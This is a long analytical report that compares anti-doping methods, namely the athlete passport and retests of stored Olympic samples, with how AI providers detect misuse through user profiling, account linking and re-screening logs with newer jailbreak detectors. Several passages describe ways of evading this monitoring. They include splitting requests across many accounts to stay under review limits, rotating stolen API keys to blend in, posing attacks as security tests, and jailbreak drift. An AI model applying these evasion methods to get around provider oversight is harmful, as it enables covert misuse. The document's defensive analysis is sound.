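Padding made single-prompt detection useless but had little effect on the buffer. Part of this difference may come from how the results were counted. The single-prompt figures seem to be per prompt, and padding makes harmful prompts rarer, while the buffer's figures are per user. More than four in five of the buffer's flags were still wrong, so a provider could use them to decide whose records to review more closely, but could hardly justify blocking people based on them.

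Harmless prompts would be easier to distinguish from harmful ones in real traffic, because most real users don't ask about hazardous subjects, whereas even the harmless prompts in the test came from questions on them. But attackers are also likely to be much rarer in real traffic, so a smaller share of flags would be correct. The simulated users were random draws of prompts, with no habits of their own, so the benchmark tests the value of a longer record but not whether comparing users with their own past would add anything.

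### Ordinary requests in real campaigns

Some real campaigns consisted of requests even more ordinary than those in the benchmark. The cases below come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Case | Reported by | What a single request looked like | What the linked record showed |
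|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches to US officials | OpenAI, February | An e-mail offering paid consulting work | Several accounts writing for the same supposed Hong Kong firm, in mainland Chinese script and mostly in mainland office hours |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | OpenAI, February | A short news article or a reader's comment | Users in several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, writing both the articles and the comments on them |
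| Campaign against US data centres | OpenAI, June | A comment or comic strip about electricity prices | Users in China posing as Americans, and work reports on how to keep fake accounts from being caught |
| Fake local news sites | Anthropic, September | A rewritten news story | One operator supplying about 70 sites, with the same story slanted in opposite directions for different readers |
| Dating apps | Anthropic, September | A friendly reply from a role-play character | More than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, on a service advertised as fully human |

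Later requests can also change the meaning of an earlier one. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. On its own, that exchange looked like a successful safeguard. The same user later asked for help editing status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Investigators often needed evidence from outside their own logs to make these links. OpenAI matched generated comments to posts on social media, and Anthropic connected the news sites through their shared hosting. As in the THG case, outsiders sometimes provided the lead. A tip from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of a campaign about African politics. All these examples come from companies describing operations they caught, so they don't show how many went unnoticed.

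### One actor with thousands of accounts

In the benchmark, each attacker uses only one account, which Anthropic's 2026 cases show can be unrealistic. Many of these cases involve distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, drew more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

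A typical prompt in the campaign asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many honest users might. The campaign became visible when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic in coordinated bursts. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt, to trace the activity to individual researchers at the company.

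The numbers grew over the following months. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so correctly linking accounts did not always identify a single customer. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such a network before it acts, instead of banning the accounts one at a time.

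Someone with a much smaller task can use the same method. Suppose a provider reviews every account that makes 5 borderline requests in a week. A user who needs 40 can avoid review by opening 10 accounts and making 4 requests from each. None of the new accounts has a history, so the provider can judge them only against population limits, as testers do with an athlete's first sample.

Linking the accounts would expose the total, but the provider would need a different limit for linked groups. Suppose innocent accounts make borderline requests independently and at random, averaging half a request a week. About 1 in 5,800 would reach the single-account limit of 5 in a given week. Ten colleagues who share an office internet connection would together average 5, so more than half of such groups would reach that limit. A group limit of 15 would wrongly flag about 1 in 4,400 of these groups and still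 catch the attacker. But if the attacker spread the requests over 80 accounts, each would average half a request a week, the same as an innocent account. The provider could not then distinguish the attacker from 80 innocent users by counting requests, even if it had linked every account. It could detect the attacker only from how the requests fitted together.

Some attackers keep almost no history on any account. Russian-speaking malware developers used temporary e-mail addresses for one-off ChatGPT sessions and made small improvements in each, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. Brown and colleagues argue that each new account takes time to set up and may need a new means of payment, and that switching accounts can itself look abnormal. These drawbacks probably deter casual users more than the companies in Anthropic's report,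 which could buy access from resellers.

### How far the passport's conditions hold

The passport relies on four conditions: each athlete has one body, the markers are stable, testers know how much clean athletes vary, and athletes must give samples.

Several people can share one account, so an account identifies a user less reliably than a body identifies an athlete. Anthropic found a reseller using a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A baseline for that account would have combined all the customers' habits, and an hour of one customer's work would hardly have changed it.

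Haemoglobin is a useful marker because EPO helps an athlete only if it raises haemoglobin. The nearest equivalent in AI misuse is the volume of requests. A company that wants to train a model on Claude's answers needs a great many of them, and a group that spies on 30 organisations has to keep using the model. Both can spread their requests over many accounts, but they cannot send far fewer without losing much of the benefit. Someone who needs only a few answers about a pathogen can reword the questions freely, so profiling is likely to be weakest against some of the most dangerous requests.

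Patterns of use also change faster than physiology. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Honest customers switch to new models too, so a sudden change like this is weak evidence of misuse.

Personal limits help much only if people differ more from one another than each person does from day to day. In the earlier haemoglobin example, the standard deviation was 9 g/L between athletes and 5 g/L within one athlete, and personal limits could eventually become about half as wide as the population limits. If the two figures were swapped, personal limits would eventually be only about 13% narrower than the population limits. It is not yet known whether model users resemble the first case or the second. One person may well ask about tax on Monday and chemistry on Tuesday, while a company's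 automated service may send the same kind of request for months.

AI providers know more than anti-doping authorities about how offenders behave. Anthropic summarised the activity of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to expand its detection of high-risk behaviour. This lets it look for users who resemble known offenders, including users with no history. The closest equivalent in anti-doping is a test for a known drug, and both approaches are weak against new methods.

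AI providers have a partial equivalent of compulsory sampling. A provider processes every request on its hosted service, whereas testers sample an athlete's blood only occasionally. But users can do some of their work with other companies' models. The dating-app operators used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic also describes a platform for life scientists that sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, which helps them find the same actors, but each company still has only part of the record of a user's activity.

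Some customers have agreements that prevent the provider from keeping their prompts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. In August, OpenAI previewed an automated system that would look for patterns across related interactions without letting the company's staff read them.

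### When a stolen key changes an account's behaviour

Personal limits are best suited to cases where someone else takes over a well-established account. A business usually connects its software to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. A thief who gets the key can use the model at the owner's expense, and the provider sees the activity under the owner's name.

Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated among the keys so that its traffic would blend in with the owners'.

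A third actor tricked an AI company's automated testing system into exposing its keys, then switched to those keys for further attacks. The actor then used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. In each of these cases, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers without breaking into Anthropic itself.

A personal baseline would expose such a theft more easily with some measures than with others. Suppose a retailer's customer-service chatbot averages 10,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 500. The 99% range is about 8,700 to 11,300, so a thief who adds 300 requests a day will not stand out by volume. But if the retailer has never sent a request about scanning networks, even a few would be unusual for that key. They would be less unusual among all users, because security companies make such requests every day.

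A key stolen from a security company would give the thief better cover, because the company's normal work already resembles an attack. A thief can also hide by rotating among many keys, which keeps the extra traffic on each one small. Anthropic's cases show why a baseline would be useful, but not how many thefts a baseline would catch.

False alarms are also easier to handle here than in most misuse cases. The provider can ask the owner, who has good reason to answer honestly, whether the new traffic is theirs and replace the key if it isn't. This first step is mild and implies no guilt, like the proposed break from competition for athletes with abnormal blood values.

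### When honest users change

Legitimate accounts can change just as abruptly. A company may set up its first security team, or a developer may connect a new product to an old API key. Personal limits would flag both. Altitude training causes a similar problem for the passport, but WADA's statistical model can correct for it if testers know where the athlete has been. AI providers usually lack comparable information, since users do not normally tell them about changes such as a new job. Personal limits would also be slow to flag a customer who had misused the AI model from the start.

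Payment, device and organisation records can supply some of the missing context. If a customer starts asking about software flaws but pays with the same card and connects from the same machines, they may plausibly have started a new project. Account theft becomes more likely if the traffic also starts coming from unfamiliar servers. A match between account details and information from outside the company can be stronger evidence. In a case described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the e-mail address used to register a ChatGPT account.

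The customer's organisation can matter as much as the content of a request. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and the application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute. Anthropic says this combination of content and institution led it to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked the exchanges. It found that the request would normally have gone through a platform for life scientists, which served dozens of researchers. The platform's developers were using Claude for their work through resellers and fake accounts.

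Each of these links can mislead. Colleagues share internet connections and company cards, so a provider that treats them as one person may blame all of them for one person's misuse. Deliberate offenders can avoid leaving shared traces. The first pool of accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba used disposable e-mail addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses.

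Microsoft usually lets customers explain before it suspends them, which is useful here because a customer can describe a new project that the classifier has no information about. But explanations need to be checked. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, told Claude that its attacks were security tests.

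## Retesting stored Olympic samples: Beijing, London and Rio

The passport lets testers compare an athlete's samples with one another. Testers can also store a sample and test it again years later, using methods that did not exist when the athlete gave it. Anti-doping bodies call this re-analysis, and the best-documented examples are the International Olympic Committee's (IOC) programmes for retesting samples from the Olympic Games.

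### From Athens to a ten-year limit

The IOC has kept samples from each Games since Athens 2004, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues explain in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results* that the IOC paid for shipping and storage because it expected tests to improve. Authorities originally had eight years to bring a charge. The 2015 World Anti-Doping Code extended this to ten, but only for samples collected from that year on. The deadline was therefore 2016 for the Beijing 2008 samples and 2020 for the London 2012 samples, and Rio 2016 was the first Summer Games with the ten-year limit. Within the limit, a result from a stored sample has the same legal force as one from a first test, as WADA (2020) confirmed when it welcomed an expansion of the storage programme.

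The first retests looked for CERA, a third-generation form of EPO. WADA, the pharmaceutical industry and the Lausanne anti-doping laboratory thought athletes were likely to use it, so they worked on a blood test between 2004 and 2008, before the drug went on sale. CERA became the most talked-about drug of the 2008 Tour de France. That October, two months after the Beijing Games, the IOC announced that it would look for CERA in samples it had already tested.

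TSR's *Une dizaine de résultats suspects à Pékin* (2008) reports that the IOC's medical director, Patrick Schamasch, also had about ten suspicious urine results from Beijing. They did not meet WADA's strict criteria for a positive test, so they counted as negative. Schamasch said the IOC would probably retest those samples too. Because the samples were stored, the IOC could follow up on results that were too weak to support a charge.

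About six months after the Games, the IOC had all the Beijing serum samples (serum is the liquid left after blood clots) tested for CERA. Six athletes tested positive, according to Kolliari-Turner and colleagues. In November 2009, about 15 months after the Games, the IOC sanctioned five of them, including a gold medallist in athletics and a silver medallist in cycling. Most later cases took much longer.

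Before the Tokyo Games, the IOC widened its storage program by setting aside up to $5 million to keep samples that national agencies and federations collect in the months before an Olympics, when athletes are more likely to be using steroids. The ITA, which runs the Olympic store, plans to keep the samples from this year's Winter Games in Milan and Cortina for up to ten years (ITA, 2026). Kolliari-Turner and colleagues note that long-term storage is not standard at continental championships, where the federations have to pay for it.

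### Long-term metabolites

CERA was a new drug that needed a new test. Most later cases involved old steroids that laboratories could already detect, but only for a short time after the last dose.

The body breaks a steroid down into several products, called metabolites, and passes them in urine. Some disappear within days, while others take weeks to clear but are present only in small amounts. When laboratories looked for the short-lived metabolites, athletes could train on steroids and stop early enough to test negative at the Games. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues conclude that the athletes caught in retests had timed their use this way.

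Chemists then found the slow-clearing products, known as long-term metabolites. They described one for metandienone (also called danabol) in 2006, several for dehydrochloromethyltestosterone (DHCMT, or Oral Turinabol) in 2012, and others for stanozolol and oxandrolone in 2013. Grigory Rodchenkov, who co-wrote the 2012 work on DHCMT, ran the Moscow laboratory that was hiding positive tests in the same period.

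A simple model shows how much difference a slow metabolite can make. If its concentration starts at *C*, halves every *h* days, and becomes undetectable below a limit *L*, a laboratory can detect it for

*h* × log₂(*C*/*L*) days.

Suppose a steroid has two metabolites. One starts at 1,000 times the detection limit and halves every 12 hours, so it stays detectable for about 5 days. The other starts at 30 times the limit but halves every 5 days, so it stays detectable for about 25. An athlete who stopped three weeks before competing would pass a test for the first and fail a test for the second. Better instruments widen the gap. If the laboratory can detect a tenth of the previous concentration, each metabolite remains detectable for another 3.3 half-lives, which adds less than 2 days for the fast one and more than 16 for the slow one.

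This is also why old urine was worth retesting. The slow metabolites had been in the Beijing samples since 2008, but the laboratory did not know to look for them. Once chemists had described them, an athlete who had timed their last dose well enough to pass in 2008 could test positive in 2016.

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues counted the substances found in the 142 athletes caught by mid-2020 through retests of the Athens, Beijing and London samples. DHCMT accounted for 100 of the 191 detections and stanozolol for 50. Nine in ten of the athletes had traces of a synthetic steroid. Retesting was good at catching steroid users but found little of the blood doping that the passport was designed to detect. The IOC had hoped for new tests for transfusions and small peptide drugs before the London samples expired, but steroids still made up most of the final results.

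### What the Beijing and London retests found

Each test uses up some of the limited urine in a stored sample. (An AI provider can re-screen a stored conversation without using it up.) To conserve urine, the IOC (2017) preferred to wait until close to the eight-year mark before retesting, unless a particular new test suited a particular group of athletes. The test for long-term metabolites justified retesting some of the London samples early. The IOC also wanted to catch past dopers before they could compete in Rio, and began gathering intelligence to do so in August 2015.

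The IOC selected 1,053 samples for retesting from about 4,800 tests at Beijing and handled 65 cases, about 6% of the samples selected. Five were the CERA cases and the other 60 came from the retests of 2016. By the time the London programme closed, the IOC and ITA had retested 2,727 samples and established 73 violations, a lower rate of 2.7%, according to ITA's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The second number is larger because disqualifying a winner can move three people up, including the athlete who came fourth.

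London's retesting programme began with the most suspect athletes and then moved on to less suspect ones, which lowered its rate of violations. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that doping fell by half between Beijing and London. At first the London programme found violations at about the same rate as Beijing's. By November 2017 the IOC had selected 584 London samples and handled 44 cases, about 7.5%, not counting five from a targeted check of Russian athletes. The other 2,143 samples in the final total produced 29 violations, or 1.4%. Some of those violations may have come from the early samples and taken longer to conclude, in which case the real gap between the early and later rates was wider.

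ITA's breakdown by sport shows how strongly the choice of samples affects the result.

| Sport (London 2012) | Samples available | Retested | Violations | Violations per 100 samples retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weightlifting | 138 | 135 | 36 | 26.7 |
| Athletics | 673 | 540 | 28 | 5.2 |
| Wrestling | 132 | 123 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Cycling | 181 | 170 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Aquatics | 591 | 483 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Rowing | 177 | 162 | 0 | 0 |

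Retesting only weightlifting and athletics would have produced a rate of 9.5%, and retesting only the other sports would have produced 0.4%, with the same Games and the same laboratory methods. Countries differed as much as sports did. The retests found 11 violations in 48 samples from Belarus and none in 230 from the United States.

None of these figures measures how common doping was. ITA chose samples based on the risk in each sport and country, investigators' findings and the condition of the sample, which pushes the rate above that of the whole field. But retests miss drugs that had already left the body or that still have no test, and they leave out athletes caught by the first test, which pushes the rate down. Some athletes gave several samples, so violations per sample is not the same as the share of athletes who doped.

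A small retesting programme can find no positives by chance. Before the Tokyo Games, Australia's anti-doping agency retested 100 samples that it had collected between 2013 and 2016 from potential Olympians and Paralympians. All were negative, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *No positive tests reported in the re-analysis of long-term storage samples*. This is weak evidence that Australian athletes were cleaner than average, because if 2.7% of such samples were positive, as in London, a batch of 100 would still contain none about 7% of the time.

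### Why did Rio produce so few cases?

When ITA (2023) launched the Rio programme, it said the limitation period would end in July 2026. It planned to start with samples from athletes still competing, so that it could catch any who had doped before the 2024 Paris Games, and to retest the rest of the selected samples in 2025.

The findings from the Rio samples came slowly. In March 2024, ITA notified the track cyclist Christos Volikakis of a finding for LGD-4033, a drug that imitates some effects of steroids, according to ITA's *Olympic Games Rio 2016 re-analysis*. That July, it notified two weightlifters who had competed in the same event, the bronze medallist Mohamed Mahmoud of Egypt and the fifth-placed Alexandr Spac of Moldova, according to ABC News' *Two weightlifters from 2016 Rio Olympics notified of adverse findings*. On 22 January 2026, ITA notified seven more athletes, bringing the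 total to ten with the programme nearly complete (ITA, 2026). That March, it announced an eleventh finding, in a weightlifter who had come fifth in the 94 kg class (ITA, 2026).

ITA had thus announced 11 findings by the deadline, and it has not published a closing total. Its announcements also don't include the number of samples retested, so nobody outside ITA can calculate the rate of findings for Rio. The rate was probably low, however. Eleven findings would be 0.4% of samples if ITA retested as many as for London, or 1% if it retested only as many as for Beijing. The rate would match London's 2.7% only if ITA retested about 410 samples.

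At least two of these findings have since become violations. The anti-doping division of CAS ruled against Spac in May 2025. On 18 September 2026 it ruled against the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov, one of the seven athletes notified in January. ITA announced in October that the panel had disqualified his fifteenth-place result and left any ban to the wrestling federation. ITA had hoped to finish all such proceedings before the July deadline, but a case can continue after it, as some London cases did.

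One explanation for the low number is that Rio's laboratory could already detect much of what retesting had found in the London samples. ITA noted in 2023 that most of the London cases came from a steroid test introduced after those Games, and that the Rio laboratory had this test in 2016. Athletes who used the steroids it detects could therefore have tested positive during the Rio Games, while others may have known about the test and changed drugs.

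The drugs found in Rio offer some support for this. The London retests produced 59 detections of DHCMT and 28 of stanozolol. ITA and news reports have named the drug in ten of the eleven Rio findings. Five involved metandienone, three DHCMT, one LGD-4033 and one ostarine, another drug with steroid-like effects, and none involved stanozolol. The two drugs that dominated the London retests nearly disappeared, as one would expect if the new test had already caught or discouraged their users.

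But the explanation is incomplete, since eight of the ten identified drugs were the old steroids metandienone and DHCMT. ITA said in January that most of the seven new findings came mainly from better sensitivity and methods for detecting new metabolites, neither of which was available in 2016. It told Bulgarian television the same, Fakti.bg reported, and added that the retests did not reflect new suspicions about particular athletes. So the test had kept improving after Rio, but its biggest gain came between 2012 and 2016, and the later improvements left fewer athletes to catch.

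At least two other things could have lowered the yield. The 2016 retests removed some past dopers from competition before Rio, as they were partly meant to do, and many athletes at the Games gave no sample that could be retested later. *Aux Jeux de Rio, la grande passoire des contrôles antidopage* (Bouchez and Guillou, 2016) summarises a scathing report by independent observers at the Games. Shortly before the opening ceremony, 4,125 entrants, more than a third of the field, had not been tested that year, and 1,913 of them competed in the ten highest-risk sports. Testers took no sample from 71% of the athletes during the Games, but the observers did not find this figure alarming, because testers now put choosing tests well ahead of doing many.

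The evidence does not show how much each of these factors mattered. A good test of the laboratory explanation would be to compare how many steroid users the first round of testing caught at London and at Rio. If Rio's laboratory caught far more, the small number of retest cases would suggest that the first round worked; otherwise, missed samples or a change of drugs would be more likely explanations.

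### Seven years late

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues also measured how long it takes to discover that an Olympic medallist doped. They collected every known violation that affected a medal at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012, 134 medals in total. The authorities identified only 35 of these cases (26%) during the Games. Retests later uncovered 57%, and the other 17% involved doping before the Games that came to light afterwards. The retest cases took an average of 6.8 years to announce, with a standard deviation of 2 years.

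The 74% figure covers only known cases, and the chance of discovering a case after the Games has changed greatly. For the Games from 1968 to 1996, the study lists 15 affected medals, all from cases discovered at the time. The IOC was not yet storing samples systematically, so the lack of later discoveries doesn't show that those Games were cleaner. The 1980 Moscow Games had no positive tests, but a later unofficial analysis suggested that about 20% of the athletes tested there had probably used testosterone. Doping affected 90 medals at Beijing and London, where retesting was extensive, and the authorities identified six of those cases during the Games.

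The time needed to develop better tests accounts for only part of the 6.8 years. The IOC already had some of the better steroid methods in 2012, when it retested urine from Athens just before that limit expired and caught five athletes. It didn't begin large-scale retesting of the Beijing urine until about four years later. Waiting let laboratories use more sensitive methods on a limited supply of urine, but it also left dopers free to compete.

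At least seven athletes appear on the IOC's lists for both Beijing and London. The Kazakh weightlifter Ilya Ilin won gold at both Games, and the IOC announced both decisions against him on the same day in November 2016. Even a prompt retest of his Beijing sample might not have kept him out of London, because chemists were only just publishing the key methods in 2012. But the rule of waiting until near the deadline to retest would have delayed his case even if the methods had been ready.

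ITA's two-phase plan for Rio reduces this drawback by retesting active athletes first and those who have probably retired later. But the plan began more than seven years after the Rio Games, and the seven findings of January 2026 came after the Paris Games.

### What a late result can restore

A retest can correct the record, transfer the medal and stop an athlete who is still competing. Spac, who had served a two-year steroid ban from 2013 to 2015, accepted a seven-year ban from July 2024 to July 2031. He also lost all his individual results from the eight years before the new ban, according to ITA (2025). A retired athlete has less to lose from a ban. One London silver medallist, a Russian wrestler, had died before the retest, so the IOC could not bring proceedings.

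Athletes who move up after a disqualification can wait years more for their medals. The IOC decides case by case whether to reallocate a medal, and only after every appeal has ended. Disqualified athletes do not always return their medals, so the IOC keeps blank ones in stock. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues mention an athlete who received his gold nine years late, from an official in an airport food court. Since 2018 the IOC has offered athletes who receive reallocated medals a choice of six settings, including a ceremony at the next Olympic Games. But they cannot recover the sponsorship and other income that a medal might have brought in the meantime.

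The loss is harder to repair for athletes who never reached the final. In January, the ITA announced an ostarine finding against the Bulgarian sprinter Ivet Lalova, who finished eighth in the 200 metres final in Rio. AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026) reports that Ella Nelson of Australia was the fastest runner to miss that final, in the only Olympic event of her career. Lalova could still contest the finding. Even if it stands, Nelson will not get to run the final, and no medals will change because Lalova finished eighth.

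Officials who reallocate medals also assume that the next athlete in line was clean. In the 77 kg weightlifting event in Rio, the original winner had already lost his title by July 2024. Sportstar explained that if Mahmoud and Spac also lost their results, the silver would go to the lifter who came fourth and the bronze to the one who came sixth. Organisers at Rio were supposed to test the top five in every event for this reason, but Bouchez and Guillou report that they did so only in the riskiest sports, and not in every event in those sports. The rule didn't cover sixth-placed athletes, so one may inherit a medal without having given a sample that could be retested.

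Shortening the retesting period would make more wrong results permanent. Some critics cited by Kolliari-Turner and colleagues argue that long periods make live sport meaningless, because spectators may not learn who really won for ten years. This seems overstated, since the results were just as wrong before anyone could check them. The critics have a stronger argument that a late medal does not replace a podium ceremony.

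Delay can also be unfair to the accused. The B sample can still be tested, but an innocent source is much harder to establish. Halep was able to trace her positive test to a contaminated supplement, but an athlete notified in 2026 about a sample from August 2016 would need to remember what they were taking almost ten years earlier and find some of the same batch to test. Under strict liability, the authorities don't have to identify the source, so delay mainly weakens the athlete's case.

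## Re-screening stored conversations with better detectors

The Olympic retests caught steroid users because chemists had learned to look for metabolites that were in the urine all along. An AI provider's misuse classifier sometimes passes a harmful conversation because it does not recognise the jailbreak. As long as the conversation is still in its logs, the provider can similarly re-screen it with a newer classifier, which may catch what the older one missed.

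### How many finds to expect

Let *N* be the number of stored conversations, *p* the share that are harmful, *s* the old classifier's sensitivity, and *r* the share of its misses that the new classifier catches. Then

new finds = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*) × *r*.

Suppose a provider has stored 100 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The old classifier caught 80 of these and missed 20. If the new classifier catches half of the missed ones, it will find 10 more harmful conversations. But if it also flags 0.01% of innocent conversations, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms. The provider can reduce these by re-screening only the riskiest logs, such as those from accounts with earlier jailbreak attempts. The second column of the table gives the results if the riskiest 1% of logs contains half of the harmful conversations.

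| | All logs | Riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations re-screened | 100 million | 1 million |
| Harmful conversations the old classifier missed | 20 | 10 |
| New finds | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 21 |

Re-screening only selected logs misses half of what a full re-screen would find, but it produces few enough flags to review by hand. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 suspicious records a week from the company's internal use of its models. At that pace, they would need almost four years to read the flags from the full re-screen and about two weeks to read those from the selected logs.

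The result also depends heavily on *s*. If the old classifier had caught 99 of the 100 harmful conversations, re-screening everything would have a 50% chance of finding the remaining one and would produce the same 10,000 false alarms. Re-screening is therefore most useful where the old classifier was weak or was not running. But a provider measures sensitivity on attacks it already knows about. A doping laboratory in early 2003 could have measured excellent sensitivity to every steroid on its list and still missed THG.

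Re-screening can improve the estimate. In the example, the provider could also run the new classifier on the 80 harmful conversations that the old one caught. If it flagged 40 of them, its sensitivity on known cases would be 50%. If it also caught 50% of the harmful conversations that the old classifier missed, the 10 it found would imply 20 misses in total. The true number is probably higher, because conversations that one classifier missed are likely to be harder for the next to detect.

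### How quickly a detector goes stale

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how a jailbreak detector's sensitivity changes as attackers adopt new methods. Privacy restrictions kept them from using a provider's real traffic, which would have been the best test, so they assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023.

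About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site, which yielded 76 distinct jailbreaks, and drew ten prompts for each day. On average, half of the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known ones. The rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest methods. Another 900 jailbreaks came from an existing collection of prompts from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, which the team relabelled before discarding most of it. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, in which the team found 54 more jailbreaks.

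Each jailbreak was a text that could be reused with many harmful requests. When a jailbreak came without a request, the researchers added a different one each time, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising common requests.

They trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so 1 − *s* in the formula grew more than 25-fold. This suggests that a provider should first re-screen the conversations that an ageing classifier passed shortly before it was replaced.

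The drift could be faster in practice. Piet and colleagues assumed attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it, and they excluded attacks spread over several messages. The jailbreaks are also from 2023, when many people were copying the same published prompts.

### What retraining and active monitoring recovered

The team next retrained the detector every week. One version learned from correct human labels for every prompt, which would cost too much in real use. The other labelled each week's prompts itself and learned from those labels as if they were correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version caught.

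| Detector | With 1% false positives | With 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labelling worked as well as human labelling because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's detector still recognised most of the new ones. But it depended on having enough human labels at the start. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% at the 1% setting, slightly fewer than the detector that was never retrained. It also did slightly worse, at 97.8%, when it used only the half of the data on which its predictions were least certain.

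These results put a lower limit on *r* for this kind of jailbreak. At the 0.1% setting, the unchanged detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained ones missed 0.3%. The retrained detectors therefore caught at least 93% of the jailbreaks that the unchanged one missed, even if the unchanged one also missed every jailbreak that they did.

A provider could not assume the same figure for its logs, because Piet and colleagues tested each retrained detector only on the following week's prompts, not on older ones. Self-training could also make a detector worse at re-screening. If it misses a jailbreak and then labels it harmless for its own training, it learns to miss that jailbreak again. To find its old mistakes, a provider needs a detector trained on labels from another source.

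Active monitoring, the team's second method, needs no training on jailbreaks. It selects conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the user's request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers show at least five kinds of harm, the text is probably a general-purpose jailbreak. The method detects a jailbreak by its effect instead of its wording, much as the athlete passport detects a drug by its effect.

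On the main dataset, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a 1% false positive rate. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but much better on two automated ones that were absent from the data. For jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, the results were:

| Unseen attack | Caught by retrained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
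|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

If a provider had used the retrained detector first and active monitoring later, *r* would have been 46% to 57% for AutoDAN and 76% to 92% for GCG. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many attacks both methods caught. The 50% in the worked example is therefore plausible for an attack that is new to the old classifier.

Piet and colleagues also give a direct figure. Of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed, 57% produced harmful answers, and active monitoring caught 75% of those. But a miss rate of 0.2% on roughly 3,500 jailbreaks is only about seven misses. The percentages fit seven misses if four produced harmful answers and active monitoring caught three of those four. That sample is too small to estimate *r* for anyone else's traffic.

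The false positive rate is a bigger obstacle. At 1%, active monitoring would raise about a million false alarms in 100 million conversations. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts. Active monitoring would be practical on stored logs only after another method had narrowed the search.

### Offline monitoring in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Classifiers checked prompts and responses in real time and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Offline monitors then searched stored conversations for harmful interactions, as far as retention and privacy rules allowed.

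An offline monitor can be slower and larger than a real-time classifier, so Anthropic expected it to perform better, although it could not intervene immediately. The company planned to use offline monitoring to measure how often harmful requests got past the real-time classifiers and how often those classifiers blocked harmless ones. It also hoped to discover new jailbreaks.

Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of finding a jailbreak, depending on the threat. In one method it uses, a language model writes many variations of the observed attack, and the company trains a classifier on them. In the company's research, this substantially reduced the success of similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, of dissimilar ones.

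This process protects future conversations. In describing it, Anthropic does not mention running the improved classifier over older logs, although by then it would have both the classifier and any logs it had not deleted. The omission matters because the company's biosecurity advisers believed that a model would help with weapons work mostly through repeated interactions over a long period, so someone whose jailbreak the company discovers in one conversation may have used it in many earlier ones.

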